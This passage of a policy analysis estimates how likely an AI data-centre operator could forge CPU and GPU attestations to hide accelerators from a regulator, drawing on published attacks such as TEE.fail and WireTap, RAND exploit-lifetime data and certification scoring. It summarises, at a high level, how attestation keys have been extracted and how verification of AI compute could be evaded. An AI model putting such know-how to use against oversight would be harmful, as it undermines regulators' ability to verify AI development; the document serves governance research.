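AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first step as a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021, and says that newer firmware prevents it. Shen and Qin quote AMD's reply that the second step, which exposes the secret, required no action because it depended on the first. But they assume that the attacker can reinstall old firmware on the server, and nobody can change the built-in startup code that accepts it. A regulator should assume that an operator that owns the machine can reinstall old firmware too.

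XCA's *Mior* (September 2026) describes another software-only attack on SEV-SNP, which lets a malicious host forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* (2026) describes a third, which leaks data such as the state of protected virtual machines, but not an attestation key.

### Has anyone extracted a GPU's own key?

No public attack appears to have extracted the device identity key from an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. SecurityWeek's article on TEE.fail, *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, can give the opposite impression because it reports that attackers can extract attestation keys and use them to compromise NVIDIA's GPU protection, but those keys belong to the CPU. Chuang and colleagues passed the GPU check by relaying another computer's attestation, which let them run AI workloads with no protection.

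The GPU's design partly explains this. Its memory sits inside the same package as the processor, so there is no slot for an interposer. Gu and colleagues also report that only one security processor on the chip can read the fused key. Other recent attacks on NVIDIA hardware had different aims. *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attack that takes control of the host computer by causing memory errors on a workstation card. Krohn's *FACEB13D exploit* (2026) reports lifting the firmware limits on a restricted NVIDIA product.

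Lack of attention may be another reason. NVIDIA's sparse documentation also slows down honest researchers, though it would slow an operator less if the operator could hire people who had worked on the chip.

A rule about approved firmware therefore depends on a key that nobody has publicly extracted. A rule about workloads also depends on the CPU's attestations, which researchers have repeatedly forged.

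### Estimating a public break rate

The table below lists how long each protection scheme was on sale before researchers first showed publicly that they could obtain a false attestation. Later processors often inherit a scheme, so one discovery can break several generations at once. Each scheme therefore appears only once, to avoid counting the same success several times.

| Scheme | On sale | First public break counted | Years |
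|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV, predecessor of SEV-SNP | June 2017 | November 2019 | 2.4 |
| AMD SEV-SNP | March 2021 | November 2021 | 0.7 |
| Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon | April 2021 | September 2025 (WireTap) | 4.5 |
| Intel TDX | January 2023 | October 2025 (TEE.fail) | 2.8 |
| NVIDIA H100 device key | October 2022 | none by December 2026 | 4.2 so far |

Shen and Qin's review of earlier research describes the two AMD breaks. In 2019 researchers used flaws in old firmware to extract the key that signed SEV's attestations. In 2021 they obtained the equivalent secrets by disturbing the processor's voltage, a method that worked on three generations of AMD processors.

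That makes four breaks in 14.6 *product-years*, or 0.27 per product-year. A product-year is one scheme on sale for one year without a public break. With so few breaks, a regulator should combine this rate with a prior and report an interval.

The usual prior for a rate is the Gamma distribution. It has two parameters, which work like data from an imaginary earlier study that saw *a* breaks in *b* product-years. If researchers then observe *k* breaks in *T* product-years, the updated belief is also a Gamma distribution, with parameters *a* + *k* and *b* + *T*. Its average is

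λ = (*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *T*)

This calculation assumes that breaks arrive at the same constant rate for every scheme counted. The example uses a prior with *a* = 1 and *b* = 10, whose average of 0.10 is the break rate assumed in the earlier illustration. The prior is vague, with a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.37. The updated average is 5/24.6, or about 0.20, twice the earlier assumption.

| Data | Breaks | Product-years | Average rate | 95% interval |
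|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five schemes | 4 | 14.6 | 0.20 | 0.07 to 0.42 |
| CPU schemes only | 4 | 10.4 | 0.25 | 0.08 to 0.50 |
| H100 device key only | 0 | 4.2 | 0.07 | 0.002 to 0.26 |
| All five, one break per research team | 2 | 14.6 | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.29 |

The last row matters because the four breaks are not independent. One group led both attacks on AMD, and the Georgia Tech and Purdue team disclosed both of its attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, within four weeks of each other. A team that breaks one scheme learns how to attack the next, so the data may contain only about two separate successes.

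The choice of prior matters less. Keeping its average at 0.10 but giving it a tenth of the weight would raise the estimate for all five schemes from 0.20 to 0.26. The dates are also uncertain. Software attacks had exposed attestation keys on earlier SGX processors, and if one of them also worked on third-generation Xeons, 4.5 years is too long. Replacing it with 1.5 years would raise the estimate from 0.20 to 0.23.

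If an operator's staff found secret breaks at the average public rate of 0.20, the silence formula would give a forgery probability of 54% after five years (23% to 82% across the 95% interval), compared with 31% in the earlier example. The rate from the H100's own record, 0.07, gives 23%. This estimate is lower mainly because the data contain no H100 break, and 4.2 years without one is not long enough to show that the key is hard to extract.

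### What the public rate misses

The public rate counts only announced breaks, but the silence formula depends on the rate at which an adversary succeeds in secret. The secret rate could be higher, because an intelligence agency has more people and better equipment than a university, or lower, because most operators have no team working on the problem.

Even researchers who report their attacks to manufacturers delay publishing them. Battering RAM became public seven months after it was privately reported, which gave the manufacturers time to prepare. Shen and Qin reported the first step of their attack to AMD on 6 January 2026, and AMD asked them to withhold it until 12 May. The dates in the table are therefore some months later than the discoveries, so the true times to a break are shorter than the table shows.

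The calculation counts only the first break of each scheme, but a scheme can be broken repeatedly. Researchers have shown ways to defeat attestation on AMD's SEV family at least six times, in 2019, 2021, 2024, 2025 and twice in 2026. That is about 0.6 times a year since the first processors went on sale. Manufacturers repaired some of these flaws, so the latest patches may restore part of the lost confidence, but another break has usually followed before long.

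**Researchers' choice of targets.** Academics prefer hardware that is common, affordable and interesting to reviewers. Many blockchain networks use SGX and TDX to protect money held on strangers' machines, which gave WireTap and TEE.fail obvious targets. A specialised AI chip with few outside users might go unexamined for years, and its clean record would mostly reflect that neglect. If governments start to rely on GPU attestations, more researchers will probably study them, and the historical rate of attacks on GPUs will then underestimate the future rate.

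A research team needs its attack to succeed only once, on a machine it has chosen, and can restart the server as often as it likes. A data centre operator hiding 2,000 accelerators must keep its forgeries working for months through software updates and repairs, and more staff will know about them. But the operator needs no permission to touch the hardware, can ruin some of it, and doesn't have to write up its method. There is not enough public evidence to tell whether these advantages outweigh the added difficulties.

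There is no evidence that anyone has used TEE.fail outside the laboratory, according to The Hacker News (2025). That is only mildly reassuring, since a successful forgery would leave little evidence.

### When the manufacturer excludes physical attacks

Intel stated that TEE.fail did not change its exclusion of physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company does not plan to provide mitigations because it also excludes physical attacks. NVIDIA excludes them too, according to an Ars Technica report reproduced by Wombatech (2025).

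This leaves a gap in the GPU scheme. Gu and colleagues describe its adversary as someone who may have physical access to the host machine and may reach its memory, but the CPU schemes that the GPU scheme depends on do not guarantee protection against an interposer on that memory.

The exclusion is reasonable for the customers the manufacturers had in mind. The Ritual engineer says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, so an outsider would struggle to attach anything to a server. The essay also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google. She thinks it is a mistake to try to remove the host from the trusted parties, since no layer of security is unbreakable. She sees the technology's value in making it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data, and says a company that stole from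 its customers could lose its whole business to one whistleblower.

Neither protection helps a regulator who suspects the operator. The guards work for the operator and would keep out inspectors as readily as anyone else. The commercial incentive is also weaker, because an operator running unlogged training on its own chips does not betray a customer.

The proposed remedies have the same weakness. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain projects now verify that a processor sits in a trusted cloud, or accept only listed processors in secure locations. Intel has proposed a signed endorsement in which a data centre's operator states that it controls a given machine. That statement would be useful to a bank renting servers, but a regulator would only be getting another promise from the operator it is checking.

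The exclusion also affects how long a break lasts. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not repair the memory encryption of current processors with a microcode update, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware does. The silence formula no longer applies to these processors, because the break is public. Unless the regulator has other assurance that nobody has tampered with the servers, it should assume *f* is close to 100% for statements from Intel's fourth-generation, fifth-generation and Xeon 6 processors held by a capable operator.

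The H100's own key is better protected, but the risk of destroying the chip during extraction would mainly deter a thief with one stolen H100. The operator in the example has 10,000 H100s, worth about $300 million at $30,000 each. Destroying 20 while learning the technique would cost it $600,000, or 0.2% of the fleet's value.

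## How long real weaknesses have stayed hidden

The disclosure rate, δ, determines how much a regulator can conclude from the absence of reported weaknesses. Laboratory attacks are weak evidence of its value, because the researchers plan to publish them. Better evidence comes from weaknesses that people found and kept for private use, and that someone else later published.

### A private collection of exploits

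In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The records came from a private group that they call BUSBY. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and these relied on vulnerabilities that had no public fix when BUSBY acquired the exploits. The records show when BUSBY found most of the vulnerabilities and when, if ever, somebody else made them public.

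Many of the exploits were still secret when the study ended in March 2016, so nobody knows how long they lasted. Leaving them out would have made the typical lifetime look too short. Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, which counts each surviving exploit as having lasted at least until the cut-off date. They could apply it to 127 of the exploits in the study.

The average life was 6.9 years, with a 95% interval from 5.4 to 8.8. A quarter of the exploits became public within 1.51 years, half within about five years, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. To estimate the average, Ablon and Bogart had to extend the curve beyond their data, which they did by assuming that exploits become public at a constant rate. The silence formula rests on the same assumption, so δ is 1/6.9, or 0.145 a year, as in the earlier example. The interval around the average gives a δ between 0.11 and 0.19.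 With a break rate of 0.10, the forgery probability, *f*, is then between 29% and 33% after five silent years, so sampling error in the average has little effect on *f*.

The constant rate is only roughly right. The quartiles imply a rate of about 0.19 a year until the first quarter of exploits had surfaced, 0.11 until half had, and 0.16 after that. Ablon and Bogart tested whether features such as the type of vulnerability or whether the source code was open predicted how long an exploit stayed hidden, and found no statistically significant predictors. With so few exploits in the sample, they could easily have missed a real difference.

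### Why the study's two main figures disagree

Ablon and Bogart also report that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of a collection of secret vulnerabilities each year. This looks like a second, much lower measurement of δ. A constant rate of 0.145 would expose 13.5% of secrets in a year.

The two figures measure different things. For the 5.7%, Ablon and Bogart calculated the share of exploits in the collection that became public each year. Before the next year's calculation, they removed those exploits and added any new ones. The 5.7% is the median of these yearly shares, so it doesn't show how many exploits surfaced in the worst years. The same calculation gives 0.87% with 90-day periods and zero with 30-day periods, because no exploits surfaced in at least half of the 30-day periods. Over the whole time covered, though, outsiders published 75 of the 207 exploits.

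The yearly count also included exploits that could not add to the disclosures, such as 21 whose vulnerabilities the vendor unknowingly removed when it rewrote the code. An exploit that BUSBY added in November had only weeks to be disclosed before its first count.

| Figure used | Implied δ | *f* after 5 silent years | *f* in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average life of 6.9 years | 0.145 | 31% | 69% |
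| 5.7% found each year | 0.059 | 36% | 100% |

The average life is the better basis for δ because it follows each secret from its discovery, as the formula does. The resulting δ may still be too high, because the survival analysis left out 13 vulnerabilities in products that vendors had stopped maintaining, which BUSBY could go on using indefinitely. A chip that its manufacturer no longer supports would be in a similar position.

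### From software secrets to broken chips

Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, raised the main objection to using these figures in policy. The debate was about whether the US government should keep vulnerabilities secret or have them fixed, and the worry was that Russian or Chinese agencies would find the same ones. RAND instead measured how often vulnerabilities became public. That figure overstates the overlap if a rival agency searches in different places, and it leaves out theft, which had recently put American hacking tools in other hands. Ablon, presenting *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* at a security conference, accepted the point about overlap, saying that the ideal comparison would be between several private collections.

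The objection is weaker for a regulator watching for published breaks, because RAND measured the step that matters to that regulator, from privately known to publicly known. It becomes serious if the regulator's own government secretly holds a break in the chip. The regulator would then want to know whether the operator has found the same break, which public data don't show. Stealing a break also raises an operator's λ, just as buying one does.

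The way secrets came to light is a more damaging problem for the formula. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stopped working because vendors changed the code, and less often because another researcher found the flaw. None believed that a leak or a customer's use had exposed an exploit, though they seldom learn what customers do. δ should count only cases where a secret break led to its own exposure. If the developers were right, such cases were rare, and *f* in the example is closer to 39% than to 31%.

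Bought exploits may not last as long as those developed in-house. BUSBY bought nine exploits from outside researchers, and none remained both secret and usable. Seven became public, and those seven lasted slightly less than a year and a half on average. Nine cases are too few to estimate a separate rate, but a seller may offer the same vulnerability to several customers, so an operator that buys its forgery method could lose it sooner than one that develops its own.

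### Certified chips and leaked keys

Nearly all of BUSBY's exploits targeted ordinary software. Security chips differ because manufacturers design them to protect keys and then pay independent laboratories to test them. Two flaws in chips from Infineon, a German manufacturer, show how long a weakness can go unnoticed despite that testing.

Infineon's chips went into identity cards and trusted platform modules, which store keys and sign attestations for PCs. From 2012 at the latest, the company's software generated RSA keys using a shortcut that left a pattern in the secret prime numbers. A team led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found the pattern in early 2017, told Infineon that February and announced it in October. The flaw, known as ROCA, let anyone compute a private key from the matching public key without touching the chip. The team estimated that this would cost $20,000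 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key. Estonia suspended the certificates of about 760,000 identity cards.

The other flaw, EUCLEAK, was in how Infineon's library produced elliptic-curve signatures. One step took slightly longer for some secret values, and an attacker could measure the difference in the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security laboratory, demonstrated this in September 2024 on a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to accounts. He needed a few minutes of physical access and equipment worth about €11,000. NinjaLab had told the device's maker, Yubico, in April. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations. Yubico warned that an attacker could also extract the key a device uses to attest its own model.

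On Android phones, the problem was that people copied the attestation keys. Each phone has a key that lets a bank, for example, check that the owner has not modified the software. Manufacturers may install the same key in up to 100,000 phones so that it can't identify one person. By 2024, hobbyists were sharing copied keys online so that modified phones would pass these checks.

| Case | In use from | Found | Made public |
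|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA | 2012 at the latest | early 2017 | October 2017 |
| EUCLEAK | about 2010 | by April 2024 | September 2024 |
| Copied Android keys | 2016 | circulating by 2024 | as Google revokes each key |

These intervals can't be averaged with RAND's, because RAND measures from when somebody secretly finds a vulnerability, while the ROCA and EUCLEAK intervals start when the flawed product went into use. Nobody knows whether an intelligence agency found either flaw first. The cases are also a biased sample, since unpublished flaws cannot appear in the table. They do show that a product can be certified, go a decade without a publicly reported flaw, and still have one that exposes keys.

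The Android keys are the exception to what RAND's developers reported, because their use exposed them. Google can find a key that strangers post on a forum, or notice when far too many phones use the same key, and then add it to a public revocation list. Someone who used a copied key for only one phone would be much harder to notice. How often breaks are disclosed therefore depends on how widely their holders share them. An operator hiding 2,000 accelerators would send its forgeries only to the regulator and would have no reason to share the method.

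### Rediscovery in the age of AI search

When RAND published its study in 2017, people found most vulnerabilities by hand or with simple automated tests. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), which examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, concluded that separate finders came across the same one more often than the 1% to 9% in earlier estimates. Language models have since made searching much easier, and the little evidence available suggests that rediscovery is now far more common.

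Software maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details. *SoK* (2026) points out that this practice assumes nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. Some maintainers now doubt this. Bagnall, a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated in a mailing-list discussion (*Re*, 2026) that perhaps a third of Samba's valid security bugs are reported more than once. He was replying to another developer, who had seen independent groups using language models report the same flaw before its fix was public.

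If a third of secrets surfaced every 90 days, δ would be about 1.6 a year, 11 times the rate from RAND's average life. With a break rate of 0.10, *f* would be only 6% after five silent years. But Bagnall gives a rough impression and no time period, so this rate is closer to a ceiling than an estimate. Samba's source code is also public, and people who put similar questions to similar models will tend to get the same answers. NVIDIA publishes much less about its chips. An adversary could also run the popular models itself, discard whatever they find and keep only the breaks the models miss.

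Rediscovery also depends on which model the searcher has. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three models on six bugs associated with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found three of the six, succeeding in five of 18 attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2, a cheaper Chinese model, found none. These results probably overstate the models' ability. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that a known bug is much easier to find when someone has pointed the model at the right part of the code than in an open search.

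A flaw can also stay unpublished after someone finds it. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that an Anthropic project to find vulnerabilities produced more than 23,000 findings but only 126 published entries. Some of the rest may be trivial, mistaken or awaiting a fix, but the gap still shows that AI can increase the number of privately known flaws much faster than the number of published ones.

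Joos also reports data from the security company VulnCheck on flaws that attackers exploited in the first half of 2026. About 23% of them had their first confirmed attack on or before the day of disclosure. For flaws attacked before that day, the lack of a public report had been misleading.

When older search methods have found no weakness in a system for years, that is now weaker evidence that it is secure. AI found twelve new vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library whose code experts had audited for more than two decades (Schneier on Security, *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, 2026).

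### Weaknesses in the mathematics

A weakness in the signature scheme itself would be the class break with the widest reach, and fixing OpenSSL's code would not help. Until recently, it also seemed the least likely class break.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme that its designers proposed as a US standard to withstand quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years over two public rounds. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography, then found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The attack halves the effective length of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, or 67 million times less. The larger versions remain impractical to break, and no deployed system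 used HAWK. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it.

The break came to light quickly because Anthropic chose to disclose it, telling HAWK's designers in June and publishing in July. The attack was also easy to check. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can run the code against a weakened version and see whether it recovers the key. Subtler results take longer to check. Claude spent a week finding a faster attack on a simplified version of the encryption standard AES, and two researchers then spent nearly a month confirming it. An operator only has to see whether a forged attestation passes, without convincing anyone else that its method is sound, so slow checking delays publication more than misuse.

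HAWK was new, but the signature schemes in today's chips have survived decades of study. Until 5 December 2026, that was a good reason to think a mathematical break unlikely. On that day, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

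An appraiser therefore can't tell from the statement whether attestation signatures are affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who says he was briefed and advises people to assume that the problem covers "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". NVIDIA, Intel and AMD chips sign attestations with elliptic-curve keys, and AMD's root certificate uses RSA. If Prince's advice describes the actual finding, and if the weakness allows forged signatures, all three would be exposed at once. But his advice is a precaution and doesn't show how far the weakness extends.

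British officials confirmed the discovery but also declined to name the algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, who called the discovery new and valid. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said it would remain "the domain of national security". That should reassure a bank, but it offers little reassurance to a regulator overseeing a data centre operator that is a state or has state support.

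The silence formula treats every break as either secret or public, and this one is in between, so an appraiser could add a separate term for it. Suppose the appraiser thinks there is a 50% chance that the weakness allows forged attestations, and a 10% chance that this operator has found it too. The product is a 5% chance that the operator can forge by this route, which raises *f* in the example from 31% to 34%. The effect is larger for a new chip, whose *f* would otherwise start at zero, because a flaw in the mathematics exists from the day the chip goes on sale. The percentages are invented, and an appraiser with access to classified briefings could choose better ones.

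### Does AI raise both rates together?

*Cryptographic agility* (2026), from Britain's NCSC, warns that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. Easier searching should help adversaries find breaks, which raises λ, and help outsiders find and publish the same ones, which raises δ. In the silence formula, multiplying both rates by the same number has the same effect as multiplying the chip's age by that number, so the two increases don't cancel. If AI doubles both rates, a five-year-old chip deserves as much confidence as a ten-year-old one did before.

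| Break rate λ | Disclosure rate δ | *f* after 5 silent years | *f* in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.145 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.10 | 0.29 | 24% | 34% |
| 0.20 | 0.145 | 54% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 0.29 | 45% | 69% |
| 0.20 | 0.58 | 31% | 34% |

If λ doubles, δ has to quadruple to keep *f* at 31% after five years. The reports from software maintainers suggest that rediscovery may have more than quadrupled for open-source code. No comparable evidence exists for the firmware or fused keys of AI chips. AI search also helps less with physical attacks, since someone still has to open the server and attach the equipment.

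The regulated operator may itself be an AI developer, which would make the balance worse. Such a company has its strongest models months before anyone else and could use them to look for weaknesses in the chips in its own data centre. Anthropic and OpenAI are also adding safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards make sense for the public, but they may keep outside researchers from rediscovering a break that an operator already has. While the company's head start lasts, λ rises for the operator before δ rises for everyone else, so the 54% in the table is a better guide than the 45%.

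## How experts rate an attacker's resources

Published attacks and old exploits show what some people have already done, but to estimate λ for a particular operator, a regulator must also judge what that operator could do. Security specialists have two established methods for this. Certification laboratories score how hard an attack is, and RAND sorts attackers by their resources. Neither method produces a yearly rate, so the regulator has to convert the ratings into λ.

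### Points for an attack

Laboratories that certify smartcards and similar chips score each attack by its *attack potential*, a measure of the total effort it takes. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) sets the rules for the European Union's certification scheme. The points below come from its February 2025 draft, but ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), a page that tracks the document's versions, lists a final text from December 2025 as the one in force.

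A laboratory scores the effort of finding the attack and the effort of repeating it on another chip, then adds the two scores. For the second score, it assumes that a different attacker repeats the attack with step-by-step instructions from the first attacker.

| Factor | Lowest to highest rating | Points for finding | Points for repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under an hour to over a month | 0 to 5 | 0 to 8 |
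| Expertise | layman to experts in several fields | 0 to 7 | 0 to 6 |
| Knowledge of the design | public to known by a few individuals | 0 to 9 | 0 to 5 |
| Access to samples | under 10 chips to over 100 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 6 |
| Equipment | none to several kinds of bespoke tool | 0 to 7 | 0 to 8 |
| Special test samples | public to never leaving the developer | 0 to 9 | none |

Price largely determines the equipment score. Tools that cost up to €10,000 count as standard, those up to €200,000 as specialised, and anything more expensive as bespoke. A high-end focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire circuits inside a chip, is bespoke.

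The total for the easiest known attack determines the chip's rating. A chip that scores 16 to 20 points resists attackers with "basic" potential. The higher ratings are "enhanced-basic" (21 to 24), "moderate" (25 to 30) and "high" (31 and above). A chip that scores below 16 gets no rating.

TEE.fail, which took attestation keys from Intel servers, shows how much the total score depends on who assigns it. The rating method was not designed for server processors, so these scores are only illustrative. They are based on the assumption that the research took more than a month.

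| Factor | Low score (finding + repeating) | High score (finding + repeating) |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 + 0 | 5 + 0 |
| Expertise | 5 + 2 | 7 + 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Access to samples | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | 1 + 2 | 3 + 4 |
| Total | 15 | 21 |

The low score comes from treating the team as experts in one field and judging their equipment by its price. The high score comes from treating them as experts in several fields and counting their custom-built circuit board as specialised equipment. One reasonable scorer could therefore give the processor no rating and another could rate it "enhanced-basic", both well below "high".

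For a regulator, the points for repeating an attack matter more than the total. Suppose someone could extract the H100's fused key with a focused ion beam, several experts and confidential design documents. An illustrative score would be 22 points for finding the attack and 14 for repeating it, for a total in the "high" band. If each further chip took four days, one machine would need about 22 years to extract 2,000 keys. An attack that exposes a master key shared by all the chips is a class break, and ENISA generally gives no points for repeating it. Its total can still equal that of an attack that the operator would have to repeat 2,000 times.

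### How well have ratings predicted breaks?

No published study appears to compare the ratings of certified chips with the attacks that later broke them. Known failures such as EUCLEAK don't show how often ratings miss a weakness, because nobody has published the number of certified chips that stayed secure.

A rating describes the easiest attack the laboratory found, which may not be the easiest one that exists. ENISA expects testing a new chip to take about three months of one person's work. The evaluators then estimate how long a full attack would take, often without completing it. The developer can challenge their scores, and if the two sides can't agree, the certification body decides. ENISA publishes only general outlines of the attack methods and refers readers to the certification bodies for rated examples, so outsiders have little to check.

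A useful test would group certified chips by band and count the breaks per product-year in each. If chips rated "high" broke much less often than chips rated "moderate", a regulator could roughly estimate λ from a chip's band. Until someone runs this test, a "high" rating is a reason to lower the estimate of λ, but by an unknown amount.

### RAND's five categories of attacker

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) covers how to prevent the theft of a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It rates attackers instead of attacks and defines five categories of *operational capacity* (OC).

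| Category | People | Time | Budget | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1, with limited expertise | several days | $1,000 | hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | 1, broadly capable | several weeks | $10,000 | individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | 10 experienced professionals | several months | $1 million | criminal groups, insiders |
| OC4 | 100, in varied professions | a year | $10 million | many foreign intelligence agencies |
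| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | years | $1 billion | top priorities of the most capable states |

The budgets are upper limits for a single operation, and each category can do everything that the lower ones can. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how to protect the techniques behind AI models, reuses the definitions unchanged.

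The operator in the example doesn't fit neatly into any category. A company with $300 million of chips could afford an OC4 budget but may lack a state's intelligence services. It also already owns the hardware, which RAND's outside attackers must first reach. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes circuits that would block unlicensed use of AI chips, mainly considers the threat from a secret, non-state project with $1 billion. That project would have an OC5 budget but not the decades of infrastructure that RAND includes in the category.

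RAND also scored, from 1 to 5, how likely each category is to succeed at each of 38 kinds of attack. It asked experts for initial scores, showed them the combined results and held workshops where they could debate the scores. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. The final scores are a "conceptual 'center of mass'" of their opinions, not a mathematical average.

Experts' views on physical attacks varied widely, and they agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. A regulator most needs expert judgment on these questions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop with 20 participants, half of them remote, and interviewed eight experts. Only three of the 20 participants specialised in hardware security. Some participants from cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protection was necessary or worth its cost, while most of those from the intelligence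 community considered it essential.

RAND gives reasons to think its scores are too low. National security experts said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Reusing an attack also costs a state less than developing it did. The scores are dated too. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents available in April 2026 gave people without special expertise much more offensive capability than language models did in 2025. This affects software attacks most, since a novice with an AI agent still can't operate an ion beam.

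### Can any AI chip resist a state?

Specialists who study AI chips mostly treat resistance to attacks by states as a goal for future hardware. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew on a workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers for *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They conclude that hardware-enabled mechanisms will need strong protection against tampering, possibly by states, and that this requires further research. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure that would withstand attacks by states, though early versions may have to compromise on security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which drew on 18 expert interviews, predicts that operators will be able to get around verification features in chips until research makes substantial progress.

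*AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that the designers of FIPS 140-3, the main US standard for tamper-resistant cryptographic hardware, did not explicitly have states in mind. It also reports that leading firms expect to need 18 months to four years to develop hardware that resists state attackers. If work began when that agenda appeared in July 2026, the first such hardware would be ready between early 2028 and mid-2030, and it would not protect H100s already in data centres.

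Ansari suggests the more modest aim of making sure that an attack by a state leaves evidence someone can detect later. He considers tampering during design or manufacture the more serious threat from states, because a backdoor inserted then would reach an entire production run. That would be a class break from the day the chips went on sale.

**Longer service gives attackers more time.** ENISA treats an attack as impractical if it takes too long to be useful. As a rule of thumb, it suggests a limit of three to five years, because issuers normally replace a generation of cards in that time. Owners may keep an H100 running much longer. In the earlier example, *f* rises from 31% after five silent years to 45% after ten.

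**Varied designs limit the damage from one break.** Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend separate suppliers for an organisation's most sensitive work, because a state may have compromised some supply chains but not all. The same reasoning applies to a fleet with several types of chip. The table shows results for 10,000 accelerators divided equally among the types, assuming the operator has an independent 10% chance of a class break in each type.

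| Chip types in the fleet | Chance it can hide 2,000 | Chance it can hide 5,000 | Chance it can hide all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 19% | 1% |
| 4 | 34% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 26% | 0.2% | about 1 in 10 billion |

Using a variety of chip types makes large violations much less likely to succeed, but it can make small ones easier, because the operator needs to break only the weakest types. In this example, a regulator worried about 2,000 hidden chips would be better off with a single type. The independence assumption is also optimistic, since different models from one manufacturer may share code or, like AMD's processors, a weakness to the same attack. The operator also chooses which chips to buy, and could favour a type whose attestations it can already forge.

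### From a score to a break rate

Of RAND's 38 attacks, "penetration of physical hardware security" is closest to extracting a key. RAND gives it a score of 1 for OC1 to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20% to 40%, and 3 means 40% to 60%.

If an attacker has probability *p* of succeeding within *T* years, and success is equally likely at any time, then

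λ = −ln(1 − *p*) / *T*

The scores supply *p*, but the regulator has to choose *T*. The table compares two choices, with δ at 0.145.

| Attacker | Chance of success | λ if that chance is per year | *f* after 5 silent years | λ if that chance covers 5 years | *f* after 5 silent years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 to OC3 | 0 to 20% | 0 to 0.22 | 0 to 58% | 0 to 0.04 | 0 to 15% |
| OC4 | 20% to 40% | 0.22 to 0.51 | 58% to 88% | 0.04 to 0.10 | 15% to 31% |
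| OC5 | 40% to 60% | 0.51 to 0.92 | 88% to 98% | 0.10 to 0.18 | 31% to 50% |

The choice of *T* changes λ by a factor of five, while the range within a score of 2 or 3 changes it only about twofold. RAND's definitions do not determine *T*. They allow a year for an OC4 operation and "years" for an OC5 operation. If "years" meant three, λ would be 0.17 to 0.31 for OC5, lower than the 0.22 to 0.51 for OC4, even though OC5 attackers can do everything OC4 attackers can.

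The five-year reading is more plausible for a single operator. Under the yearly reading, a team that fails one year has the same chance of succeeding the next, although whatever stopped it will probably still be there. An operator that keeps hiring better people or buying better tools would fall between the two readings.

The regulator must also judge which category the operator belongs to and whether a score for stealing weights applies to forging attestations. RAND scored attacks on a single target, but hiding 2,000 accelerators might take 2,000 extractions, so the score is too high for attacks that break only one device at a time. It may be too low in another respect, because RAND considered whether an attacker would accept the costs and risks, and an operator working on its own chips risks much less than a thief.

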